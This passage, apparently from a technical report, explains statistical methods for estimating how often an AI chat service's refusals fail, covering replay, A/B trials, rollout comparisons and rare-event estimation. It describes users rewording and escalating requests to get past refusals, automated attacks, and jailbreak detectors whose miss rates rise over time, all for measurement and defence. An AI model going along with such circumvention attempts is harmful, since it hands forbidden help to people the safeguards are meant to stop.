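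A bigger difficulty is the small number of attempts. If 0.32% of WildChat messages were attempts, as in the invented service, 100,000 conversations replayed at one turn each would contain about 320 attempts. The standard error of the 6-point difference between the two models would then be about 1.9 points instead of 0.8. An outsider could still detect a 6-point difference, but probably not one of 2 or 3 points.

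Estimating a chat product's failure rate by replay also depends on access to its safeguards. Sheahan and Carroll replayed WildChat with the same safeguards OpenAI used in ChatGPT. Someone using a paid API may get different filters from those in the chat product, and the resulting rate would then apply to the API.

Public conversations make it possible to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag responses it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations, and the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. The agreement could mean that ordinary conversations reveal how a model behaves in extreme situations, or that common, minor faults dominate both scores. GPT-5.4 may also have favoured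 OpenAI's models. Using a second judge hardly changed the order, but that judge was also from OpenAI.

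## Comparing safeguards in live traffic

Replay shows how a new model would answer old requests, but not how people would react to its answers over the following weeks. To learn that, an operator has to compare safeguards in live traffic. The comparison is most trustworthy when the operator assigns safeguards to users at random. An operator that can't do this may still learn something from random variation in a model's responses. Comparing traffic before and after a change is the weakest approach, because so much else can change at the same time.

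### Assigning users at random

In a randomised trial, often called an A/B test, the operator assigns each account at random to the old or the new safeguard and keeps that assignment until the trial ends. The two groups, called arms, then differ only by chance in what their users want and how persistent they are. News events and seasonal changes affect both arms alike.

The operator should assign each user, rather than each conversation, to either the old or the new safeguard. Otherwise, someone refused under the new safeguard could open another conversation under the old safeguard and succeed there. The failure would count against the old safeguard, even though the new one's refusal prompted the extra attempt. People with several accounts can still encounter both safeguards.

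The operator also needs to choose the outcome measure before the trial, because different measures can give different results. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a trial, unrelated to safety, that randomly assigned 2,674 users of a conversational assistant to an old or a new design. The share of responses offering to connect the user to a human fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, confirming a reduction first seen in replay. But the rate at which users reached a human hardly changed (8.56% and 8.20%). A safeguard trial could similarly find that far fewer responses sound compliant, while users get about as much forbidden help as before.

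Setting the test plan in advance also limits false alarms. If an operator tests 20 independent categories at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" change when nothing has changed. If it tests a single outcome after each of ten equal batches of data and stops at the first significant result, its false-alarm rate is about 19% instead of 5%.

Trials of refusals raise an ethical problem. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, points out that testing a looser refusal policy means deliberately answering risky requests that the current policy would refuse. The objection is weaker if the trial compares the current safeguard with a stricter one, since nobody gets less protection than before. But if the stricter safeguard works, delaying it allows failures it would have prevented. If the invented service kept 5% of its users on the old safeguard for a month, they would account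 for about 225 failures. A new safeguard that halves failures would have prevented about 112 of these, probably including one of the 50 grave ones. The operator could give everyone the new safeguard for the gravest categories, but then the trial could not measure its effect on them.

Companies that build products on another company's model often can't run such a trial. Kireyev notes that they don't control the model's refusals, and that switching providers would change capability, style, speed and cost at the same time.

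### How large the trial has to be

Let $p_0$ be the failure rate under the old safeguard and $p_1$ the rate under the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, each arm needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\right]}{(p_0 - p_1)^2}$$

observations. The table applies this to a safeguard that halves the invented service's failure rate.

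| | All turns | First attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Old rate | 45 per 100,000 | 14% |
| New rate | 22.5 per 100,000 | 7% |
| Labels needed per arm | About 105,000 | About 300 |
| Failures expected, old arm | 47 | 42 |
| Failures expected, new arm | 24 | 21 |

Both trials need about the same number of failures. The first needs 350 times as many labels because almost all of its labels go to harmless turns. To avoid that extra labeling, the operator has to find the attempts without labeling most turns. Attempts make up 0.32% of turns, so 300 of them are spread over about 94,000 turns. A risk score can help find them, but it has to find them equally well in both arms, and the operator has to weight the sample as before.

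The figure of 300 holds only for each user's first attempt after assignment. Before that attempt, no user has had a forbidden request refused or fulfilled under their assigned safeguard, so the attempts in the two arms are comparable. Afterwards, the safeguard influences who tries again and what they ask for.

Suppose 1,000 people in each arm of a randomized test make a first attempt to get forbidden help, and both safeguards fail on 14% of these attempts, leaving 860 people refused in each arm. The old safeguard refuses politely and half of them try again, while the new one refuses bluntly and 90% do. If 5% of the second attempts succeed in both arms, the failure rate over all attempts is 11.3% under the old safeguard (162 of 1,430) and 10.1% under the new one (179 of 1,774). The new safeguard looks better, even though it is no better at refusing and 17 more people got forbidden help. Random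 assignment doesn't prevent this error, because the safeguards affect what share of the attempts are second attempts.

In the invented service, 6,000 people make an attempt each month, so collecting 300 first attempts per arm in a month would require 5% of users in each. If everyone else gets the new safeguard, the estimate for that arm is more precise, so the old arm would need only about 200 first attempts, or a little over 3% of users.

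To measure a safeguard's total effect, including the retries it provokes, the operator can compare failures per assigned user. This makes repeated failures by the same person more important. Let $s$ be the share of an arm's turns that the operator labels, and $m$ the number of failures by the user behind a typical failure. The variance of the arm's failure count grows by a factor of about

$$1 + s(m-1).$$

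In the invented service, users who get forbidden help get it 2.5 times on average. If every such user got it that many times, the variance would be 15% higher than for the same number of independent failures when a tenth of the turns are labelled, and 150% higher when all of them are. A few very persistent users would raise it further. In Kireyev's data, treating conversations as independent gave one estimate a 95% interval from 6.0 to 10.3 percentage points. Allowing for repeated users widened it to between −5.9 and 22.2.

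Detecting changes in rare failures takes very large trials. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, OpenAI found that the model did worse than its predecessor on self-harm in offline tests. Online experiments showed no increase in undesirable self-harm responses, and OpenAI planned to investigate the discrepancy. How reassuring the online result is depends on the size of the experiments. Williams and colleagues found about 5 unsafe self-harm responses per 100,000 turns in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. Detecting a doubling of that rate with 80% power would take about 470,000 labelled turns per arm.

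### A cheaper measure for many trials

An operator running hundreds of trials can't label a new sample for each. At Pinterest, labelling every trial arm every day would take about a billion labels per category per year. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a surrogate measure, a cheap substitute for labelling, that the company has used since January 2026. It covers about 250 arms a day.

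The system sorts content into buckets by model score. From Pinterest's existing daily labelled sample, it estimates the share $P_b$ of views in bucket $b$ that go to content of the kind it is measuring. For each arm it then needs only the share $c_b$ of views that fall in each bucket, which it can count from the logs:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{arm}} = \sum_b c_b P_b.$$

Xu and colleagues checked this against direct labelling. In one experiment, Pinterest filtered out high-scoring content in two categories.

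| | Control arm | Filtered arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First category, labelled | 3.61% | 2.91% | −0.70 points |
| First category, surrogate | 3.81% | 2.78% | −1.03 points |
| Second category, labelled | 1.32% | 1.01% | −0.31 points |
| Second category, surrogate | 1.36% | 0.87% | −0.49 points |

The surrogate detected both effects but overestimated them by about 50%. This may be because the filter and the surrogate used the same scores. A fraud filter that shares a classifier with its detector has the same problem.

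The surrogate's 95% interval contained the labelled estimate in 92% of about 300 audits. These audits checked estimates of prevalence levels, and the filtering experiment shows that fairly accurate estimates of two levels can still give a poor estimate of the difference between them.

The surrogate can also detect small changes by comparing the arms every day. In another experiment, direct labelling gave 3.83% and 3.67%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.31). The surrogate's daily estimates were consistently lower in the treatment arm, by 0.16 points on average, and a test that counts the days on which each arm was lower gave p < 0.001. But each arm contains the same people every day, so the days are not independent. An arm that happened to contain people who see less of this content would be lower day after day. This is probably a small problem with Pinterest's large audience,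 and the same test found no difference in an experiment that only changed an icon. In the invented service, a 5% arm would have only about 90 users who get forbidden help, and a few of them could shift the result every day.

The method also assumes that items with a given score are equally likely to be violations in every arm, which is a bigger obstacle for chat services. The assumption is reasonable for images, because whether an image breaks a rule doesn't depend on who sees it. A chat safeguard, however, changes the response itself. In the invented service, 1% of turns have high scores and 3% of those are failures, while 0.015% of the low-score turns are failures. Suppose a new model halves the failure rate among high-score turns, but the scores stay the same because they depend mainly on the request. Prevalence falls from 45 to 30 per 100,000, yet the surrogate gives 45 for both arms.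 A chat operator would therefore have to label a sample from each arm, so the method would save much less labeling.

### Chance variation in a model's own responses

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request in one conversation and fulfil the same request in another. Kireyev used this variation as a natural experiment to study how refusals affect users. The study covers 15 models in two public datasets, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. For each conversation with a risky first request, Kireyev recorded whether the model refused and whether the user then sent another message. One request appeared word for word in ten conversations with the same version of GPT-4 Turbo, which refused it nine times and answered it once.

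Directly comparing refused and answered requests would be misleading, because the riskiest requests are refused most often and tend to come from people who leave early anyway. Users of the model Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the gap was only 3 points after adjusting for what they had asked.

Kireyev adjusted for this in two main ways. Matching pairs each refused request with an answered one that has nearly the same meaning and the same risk score. Weighting uses all the conversations. For a request $X$, one model predicts the chance $e(X)$ of a refusal and another predicts the chance $m(X)$ that the user would continue after an answer. If $Y$ is 1 when the user continues and 0 otherwise, the estimated effect on the $n_R$ refused conversations is

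$$\frac{1}{n_R}\left[\sum_{\text{refused}} \big(Y - m(X)\big) \;-\; \sum_{\text{answered}} \frac{e(X)}{1-e(X)}\big(Y - m(X)\big)\right].$$

The first sum compares what users did after a refusal with what they would probably have done after an answer. The second sum corrects errors in that prediction, giving most weight to answered requests that resemble the refused ones. With enough data, the estimate is correct if either of the two prediction models is correct.

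For 13 combinations of model and dataset, the study could precisely measure how a refusal affected whether users sent another message. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send one. In the other six, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

These results assume that the adjustment includes everything that affects both the refusal and the user's next step, but it might miss something like a small difference in wording. In six of the 13 combinations, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result. The other seven results are less robust. The method also needs answered requests that are comparable to the refused ones, and there are few of these when a model nearly always refuses. The study excluded Llama-2-13b-chat, which refused 68% of risky requests, from the main results because it had too few. An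 operator would have the same difficulty with the most serious requests, which a good safeguard refuses almost every time.

Kireyev's estimates describe how users react to refusals, not how often refusals fail. They matter for failure rates because they show that a refusal changes who remains in the log. Some users leave, and many who stay keep trying to get an answer. A language model judge classified 3,046 messages that users sent after a refusal. Of those that weren't blank, 58% repeated or reworded the request and another 20% escalated the effort to get around the refusal. Only 6.5% of messages sent after an answer were escalations.

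Suppose a safeguard refuses 1,000 people, 200 of whom are persistent. If 80% of the persistent people and 20% of the others try again, half of those who try again are persistent (160 of 320). When a safeguard refuses more people, later attempts can therefore be harder to stop on average, which can hide some of the safeguard's benefit, as bans can.

An operator could apply the same method to a different outcome, such as whether the user gets forbidden help later in the conversation. This would show how much protection a single refusal gives without assigning anyone to a weaker safeguard, but it wouldn't compare two versions of the safeguard.

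### Before and after a change

Most often, operators can only compare the periods before and after a release. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), for example, estimates that the rate of responses in live traffic that fell short of the company's standards dropped by 65% for severe mental health symptoms and for self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance, compared with the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI rolled out other safeguards along with the new model during the period the self-harm figure covers, so that figure at best measures their combined effect. OpenAI also cautions that small measurement differences can greatly change figures for such rare conversations, and that later figures may not be comparable.

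Rates can rise or fall a lot from one release to the next. The table gives four of the rates, per 100,000 turns, that Williams and colleagues measured in ChatGPT traffic.

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

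Rates also moved while a single model was in service, so these changes may not be due to the models. Across the categories, the median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between one deployment and the next. Changes between deployments were larger only among the biggest movements, those above the 75th percentile. OpenAI also updated the model's standing instructions during deployments, which may account for some of the variation within them. Sampling error probably accounts for some too. At 10 failures per 100,000 turns, a sample of 200,000 turns contains about 20 failures, or very few per week.

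Changes in users' requests can greatly change the refusal rate even when the model stays the same. In Kireyev's WildChat data, one fixed version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 8.4% of risky requests in November 2023 and 25.4% in March 2024. An analyst with only those two figures might have concluded that the developer had made the model much stricter.

An operator can detect smaller drops in the failure rate by comparing several weeks before the change with several weeks after. Suppose the weekly rate varies with a standard deviation of 20% of its average when nothing has changed. With one week on each side, the operator could not distinguish a drop of less than about 55% from ordinary variation. With four weeks on each side, the threshold falls to about 28%. These figures assume the weeks vary independently. If the rate drifts slowly, extra weeks help less.

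The detector's accuracy may also change. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) used one month of data from 2023 to train a detector of attempts to get around safeguards, then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of attempts it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The researchers simulated much of the timeline from votes on a website where people shared such attempts, so accuracy may decline at a different speed in a real service.

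If an operator uses the detector only to count attempts, the decline lowers the count by about 5%, which is small compared with most other errors. If the operator also uses it to block attempts, the number that get past it rises from 20 to 550 in every 10,000.

In the same study, retraining the detector every week on its own labels kept its miss rate at 0.3%, compared with 4% without retraining. Both versions wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. But retraining also changes the tool used for measurement, so for a before-and-after comparison, the operator should run the same version of the judge on stored traffic from both periods and measure its error rates separately in each.

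### Staggered rollouts

If the operator introduces a safeguard in one region or group of accounts before another, the group still waiting can show what would have happened without it. This design, called difference-in-differences, is similar to the earlier use of control categories, but the control is a group of users instead of a category of failure. Suppose the invented service turns on a new safeguard in region A at the start of the second month, and both regions have equal traffic. The rates are failures per 100,000 turns.

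| | First month | Second month | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A (new safeguard in second month) | 50 | 30 | 0.60 |
| Region B (old safeguard throughout) | 40 | 36 | 0.90 |

Failures fell by 40% in region A, but also by 10% in region B, where nothing had changed. The estimated risk ratio is 0.60 / 0.90, or 0.67, so the safeguard prevented a third of failures. Comparing the two regions in the second month alone would have given an estimated reduction of 17%, because region A had more failures to begin with.

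The operator could subtract instead of dividing. Failures fell by 20 per 100,000 in region A and by 4 in region B, so the effect is a reduction of 16 per 100,000, or 35% of the 46 that region A would otherwise have had. Ratios usually suit refusal failures better, because a change in the number of attempts changes the number of failures proportionally.

This design needs more data than a randomised trial because all four rates are uncertain. If each rate is estimated from 100,000 labelled turns, the 95% interval for the safeguard's effect runs from a 65% reduction to a 26% increase. A randomised trial with the same 400,000 labels, and rates of 45 per 100,000 turns in one arm and 30 in the other, would give an interval from an 8% to a 52% reduction.

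The estimate also assumes that, without the new safeguard, failures in both regions would have changed by the same factor. The next table shows how the estimate can be wrong if that assumption is false, using a safeguard that actually prevents a third of failures.

| What else happens in the second month | Region A | Region B | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 36 | 33% |
| Stricter rules in region A make a fifth more responses count as failures | 36 | 36 | 20% |
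| A news event raises attempts in region B by a quarter | 30 | 45 | 47% |
| Persistent users move from A to B, taking 4 failures per 100,000 turns with them | 26 | 40 | 48% |
| The judge mistakes some of the new safeguard's safe answers for failures | 39 | 36 | 13% |

Migration is especially damaging because it lowers one rate and raises the other. It is also likely, since people who are refused more often in one region have a reason to try to get into another.

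A new judge can distort the result even if the operator introduces it in both regions on the same day. If it wrongly flags 10 more turns per 100,000 in each region, the second-month rates become 40 and 46, and the reduction calculated from the ratio falls to 30%. Subtraction still gives 16 per 100,000 because the extra flags cancel. If the new judge instead missed the same share of failures in both regions, the ratio would stay correct but subtraction would give the wrong result. The operator can avoid having to choose between the two methods by relabelling both months with one judge.

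Several months of data from before the rollout help test the main assumption. If the two regions' failure rates were already diverging, region B is a poor guide to what would have happened in region A without the rollout. Similar trends support the assumption, but they can't rule out the effect of a news event or policy change in the month of the rollout.

With more than two groups, the operator can repeat the comparison each time another group gets the safeguard. It should compare that group only with groups that don't have it yet, because failure rates in groups that switched earlier may still be changing as users adapt. The operator should also choose the order of the groups at random. Failures in a region where they have just spiked will probably fall anyway, so if that region goes first, the drop will look like an effect of the safeguard.

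## Repeated attempts and failures too rare to observe

An operator can't tell from the failure rate per attempt how likely a persistent user is to get forbidden help eventually, because that also depends on how failures are spread among requests. The operator's sample may also miss the rarest failures entirely, even though a large service can produce some every month.

### From one attempt to many

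If refusals fail with probability $f$ on every attempt, independently of earlier ones, the chance of at least one failure in $N$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-f)^N.$$

With a rate of 14% and five attempts, this is 53%.

Now suppose that refusals fail 95% of the time on a tenth of requests and 5% of the time on the rest. The average is still 14%, but the chance that someone who sends the same request five times succeeds at least once is

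$$0.1\,(1 - 0.05^5) + 0.9\,(1 - 0.95^5) \approx 30\%.$$

Nine users in ten have a request that the model nearly always refuses, so repeating it helps them only a little. In the extreme case, refusals always fail on 14% of requests and never on the others, so a user's chance of success stays at 14% however often they try. For a given average failure rate, the more the rate varies between requests, the lower a user's chance of succeeding by repeating the same request.

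Real users often reword their requests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model rewrite 309 harmful requests 25 times each without trying to defeat any safeguard. Rewording often changed the estimated chance of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. If each rewording were equivalent to a new request drawn at random, the chance over five attempts would return to 53%. It could be higher still if users learn from each refusal how to word the next request.

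In the invented service, users who try to get forbidden help make 5.3 attempts on average, and 30% of them succeed. The formula for independent attempts would give 55%. The gap could come from variation between requests or from variation between users, some of whom try once and others dozens of times. An operator that wants only the current rate per user should therefore measure it directly by sampling users. Converting from a rate per attempt is useful for forecasting, for example to estimate how well a new model would withstand 50 tries at the same request.

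### Measuring the spread between requests

A log usually holds one response to each request, so the operator can't tell from it whether the model would have answered differently a second time. To find out, the operator can replay each request and generate several responses. Even two are informative. If every request had a failure rate of 14%, both responses would be failures for 2% of requests, compared with 9% in the example with easy and hard requests.

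Harmful prompts can differ widely in how likely a model is to refuse them. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 876 harmful prompts, each under 20 combinations of random seed and sampling settings, and 83.1% of all responses were refusals. If every prompt had the same chance of refusal, about 98% of prompts would have received more than one kind of response, but only 32% did. Some of those changes may be labelling errors, since a second judge put the figure at 27%.

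A beta distribution is a convenient model of such variation. It describes a quantity between 0 and 1, here a request's failure rate, with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The average rate is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the smaller the sum $\alpha+\beta$, the more the rates cluster near 0 and 1. The chance of at least one failure in $N$ tries at a randomly chosen request is

$$1 - \prod_{j=0}^{N-1}\frac{\beta + j}{\alpha + \beta + j}.$$

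For large $N$, the share of requests that have never failed shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this to predict the result of many tries from a few. They generate $n$ responses to each request, estimate $\alpha$ from the numbers of failures, and record the share $A_n$ of requests that failed at least once. The prediction for $N$ tries is

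$$A_N \approx 1 - (1 - A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.3 and the model fails to refuse 60% of requests at least once in 100 tries, it will fail to refuse about 80% at least once in 1,000 tries.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with 12 combinations of attack method, model and judge. When they used 100 tries per request to predict the result of 1,000 tries, their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed failure rate into the formula for independent attempts, was off by 12.0 points. It usually predicts too little risk because it gives a request with no failures in 100 tries a zero chance of ever failing.

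Their results also show that single-try rates can rank threats wrongly, since one attack method succeeded less often than another on the first try but more often within 15 tries. In a test closer to what an operator's data might look like, the number of tries varied randomly between requests and averaged about 50. Predictions for 200 tries were off by up to 6 points. All of these tests used benchmark requests and automated attacks, so they don't show how well the method would work for real users.

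The beta distribution can fit the available data and still give a bad forecast. In the example with easy and hard requests, suppose an operator generates two responses per request and chooses the beta distribution that matches both the 14% average failure rate and the 9% rate of double failures. It predicts a 25% chance of at least one failure in five tries, when the true chance is 30%, and a 39% chance in 50 tries, when the true chance is 93%. The forecasts are too low because this distribution implies that many requests almost never fail, whereas every request in the example fails at least 5% of the time. The operator can't distinguish these cases with two responses per request but could with 20, because 64% of the hard requests would have failed at least once by then.

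### When the sample contains no failures

If a random sample of $n$ turns contains no failures of some kind, the true rate isn't necessarily zero. The 95% upper limit is the rate $p$ at which an empty sample would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a random sample of n turns contains no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Suppose a service handles 10 million turns a month, labels 200,000 random turns, and finds no grave failures. The upper limit is then 1.5 per 100,000 turns, or 150 a month. If the true number is 50 a month, a sample of this size would contain no grave failures 37% of the time.

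The rule assumes perfect labels. If the judge catches only 80% of grave failures, the limit rises to about 190 a month. If the sample is drawn by risk score, the operator has to apply the rule to each group separately. If the 20,000 low-score turns in the earlier worked sample had contained no failures, there could still have been up to 1,485 failures a month among the 9,900,000 low-score turns.

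An operator that relies on an audit to find new kinds of failure needs a higher threshold, since a single odd response is easy to overlook. Before examining GPT-5.4's traffic, Williams and colleagues predicted that it would contain no new type of misaligned behaviour above a rate of about 2.9 per 100,000 turns. They assumed they would notice any type that occurred at least ten times in an audit of about 700,000 turns. They allowed for up to ten new types and accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one, or 0.5% for each type.

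The threshold is therefore the rate at which a type has a 99.5% chance of occurring at least ten times, which requires an expected count of 20. A threshold of ten in 700,000, or 1.4 per 100,000, would be too low, because a type that common would reach ten occurrences only 54% of the time.

The audit found no new type. How much this rules out depends on whether the audit detects every type that occurs ten times. The evidence that it does is one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, which it detected in retrospect. Even a perfect audit could miss many severe failures. In the invented service, 2.9 per 100,000 turns is about 290 a month, nearly six times the number of grave failures.

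### Risk over requests and over responses

To estimate rates far below these limits, researchers use methods that don't depend on seeing failures in an ordinary sample. It helps to write the overall failure rate as an average over requests,

$$f = \text{average over requests } x \text{ of } Q(x),$$

where $Q(x)$ is the chance that the model gives forbidden help in response to request $x$. A failure can be rare because few requests are dangerous, or because the model rarely gives a harmful response to any of them.

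*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the riskiest requests in a small set. Angell and colleagues sample from a less safe version of the model. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common events.

| Method | Covers variation between requests? | Covers variation between responses? | Checked on real traffic? |
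|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | Yes | Yes, through each request's $Q(x)$ | Only on public chatbot prompts, for a different outcome |
| Less safe version | No, it takes one request at a time | Yes | Apparently not |
| Chain of events | Yes, within a fixed set of attacks | Yes | Apparently not |

### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Jones and colleagues first estimate $Q(x)$ for each request in an evaluation set. They convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log Q)$, and assume that the share $S$ of requests scoring above $\psi$ follows a straight line at the top of the range:

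$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b.$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to predict the riskiest request in a much larger set.

Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 requests have a $Q$ of at least 1 in 100,000, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have a $Q$ of at least 1 in 10,000. $-\log Q$ then falls by a fifth, from 11.5 to 9.2. If the straight line continues, it falls by another fifth each time the fraction of requests shrinks by a factor of ten, so the riskiest 1 in 100,000 requests should have a $Q$ of at least about 1 in 360. An operator could expect such a request in a large deployment even if the evaluation had produced no failures.

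In the main tests, a language model wrote requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest $Q$ among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. When the researchers used 1,000 requests to forecast the chance that at least one response would be harmful, they were typically off by a factor of about 20.

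Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. A smaller test generated 100 to 500 responses per request and checked whether each contained a key word. In that test, the forecasts were right three quarters of the time about whether the highest $Q$ would exceed 50%.

The main assumption is that the evaluation set contains the same kinds of request as the larger set. Suppose one especially dangerous kind makes up 1 in 10,000 requests. An evaluation set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the evaluation set contains none, the fitted line describes only the other requests, and the forecast is too low.

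In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took real users' prompts from WildChat that were marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. An offensive first word isn't a refusal failure, so the size of the error may be different for refusals, but a service's log could easily contain rare kinds of request that a small sample lacks.

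Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to fine-tune the model until forecasts of its riskiest responses become accurate. On the toxic prompts, this typically cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about three. Fine-tuning changes the model the operator wanted to measure, so the operator would have to check that the new version was no less safe.

### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

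Angell and colleagues estimate $Q(x)$ for one request at a time. They modify a copy of the model so that it gives harmful responses more often, draw $k$ responses $y_i$ from the copy, and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

$$\hat Q(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(y_i \mid x)}{p_{\text{copy}}(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i),$$

where $h(y_i)$ is 1 if the judge labels the response harmful and 0 otherwise. This is called importance sampling. It is the same inverse weighting that an operator uses when it samples turns by risk score, applied to responses.

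Suppose the original model gives a harmful response 1 time in 10,000 and the copy does so 1 time in 5. Of 500 responses from the copy, about 100 are harmful. If each has a weight of 1/2,000, the estimate is (100 × 1/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 9% of its value. Five hundred responses from the original model would probably contain no harmful ones. In practice the weights vary, and a harmful response that the original is fairly likely to write but the copy rarely writes can distort the estimate because its weight is so large.

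In tests on 313 harmful requests and five open-weight models, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The comparison used 10,000 ordinary responses per request, which would contain only about one failure if the model failed 1 time in 10,000. Much lower estimates, such as 5 in a trillion, therefore have no independent check.

The same data show that checking one response per request can miss most of the requests that sometimes draw a harmful one. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of requests, but 74% of requests drew at least one harmful response over 10,000 responses each. However, if a judge wrongly flagged just 1 in 10,000 harmless responses, 63% of the requests that drew only harmless responses would appear to have failed at least once. Importance sampling doesn't correct for these false flags.

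A second team, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), got less accurate results from the method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with about 1,000 responses per estimate, and its average estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129% in three categories of harm. The third comparison is the least certain because its reference value came from only about 25 failures. Liu and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, whose errors were 14% to 26%. Their method samples only from the original model. It pauses partway through the responses and generates more continuations of those that seem to be heading toward harm and fewer of the rest.

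Liu and colleagues also found that importance-sampling estimates can be too low when the definition of failure widens after the responses have been generated. In an experiment with a small story-writing model, the estimate was off by 3% under the original definition. Reusing the same responses under three progressively broader definitions made the estimates 20%, 36% and 58% too low, because the modified copy's responses were concentrated on the original kind of failure. An operator that tightens its policy should therefore build a new copy and sample again.

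Another limitation is that building the copy requires examples of the failure, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out. Its method trains the copy on a signal that doesn't require such examples. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, this method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. The events were appearances of particular tokens (the units of text a model produces), chosen because their true probabilities can be verified, but harmful responses take many more forms.

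To get a failure rate for a service, an operator would have to apply importance sampling to each attempt in a probability sample of its logs and average the results. The method requires the model weights, which the operator has but outsiders usually lack. But precise estimates for each request don't make up for a small sample of requests. Suppose 999 of 1,000 sampled attempts have a $Q$ of 1 in a million and the other has a $Q$ of 1%. That single attempt accounts for about 90% of the average, and a sample that missed it would give an estimate about 11 times lower.

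### A chain of easier events

The third method writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. If $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_L$ are events that come progressively closer to a failure, each containing the next, then

$$P(F_L) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_L \mid F_{L-1}).$$

At each step, the method scores its samples by how close they are to a failure, keeps the top tenth, and generates more like them. If each step has a probability of 1 in 10, five steps have a combined probability of 1 in 100,000. With 20,000 samples per step, the method needs about 100,000 samples in total, whereas ordinary sampling would need about 10 million for a good estimate.

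The difficulty is measuring how close a conversation is to a failure. Wang and colleagues record the internal state of a judge model, Llama Guard 3, as it processes the conversation, and compare that state with the model's states for known failures. The chain then estimates the share of conversations that fall in a region near those failures. To get the failure rate, they multiply this share by the fraction of conversations in the region that are failures, then divide by the fraction of all failures that are in the region. If 20% of conversations fall in the region, 60% of those are failures, and the region contains 80% of all failures, the failure rate is 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.8, or 15%.

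Wang and colleagues tested the method on about 40,000 records from simulated conversations, in which an automated attacker made up to 20 attempts at each goal. The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. For a different style of attack, the error was about 42%. Recalculating the conversion with labelled examples of that style reduced the error to 2.9%. An operator would need such examples for every style of attack in its traffic, including styles it hasn't discovered.

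The paper also proves that, with 95% confidence, the method's estimate is at most 20 times the true probability if each step doesn't overestimate on average. There is no matching limit on underestimates, which matter more when an operator is deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar chain to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It tests the chain on particular target tokens, as Yang and colleagues do, and not on refusal failures.

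Failures are rare in *SCARCE* mostly because the paper assumes that attacks make up a small share of traffic. The simulated attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time at each turn, a rate that ordinary sampling could easily have measured. To represent a whole service, Wang and colleagues multiply that rate by an assumed adversarial share $\eta$, the fraction of traffic that consists of attacks, and treat failures in other traffic as negligible. With a success rate of 15%, an $\eta$ of 1 in 1,000 gives 15 failures per 100,000 turns, and an $\eta$ of 1 in 100 gives 150.

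The same product gives prevalence in the invented service, but Wang and colleagues had no traffic from which to estimate $\eta$, and they exclude open-ended deployment from their method's scope. An operator can estimate the share of attempts from a probability sample of its log, but it would also have to replace the simulated attacks with real attempts, which may succeed at a very different rate.

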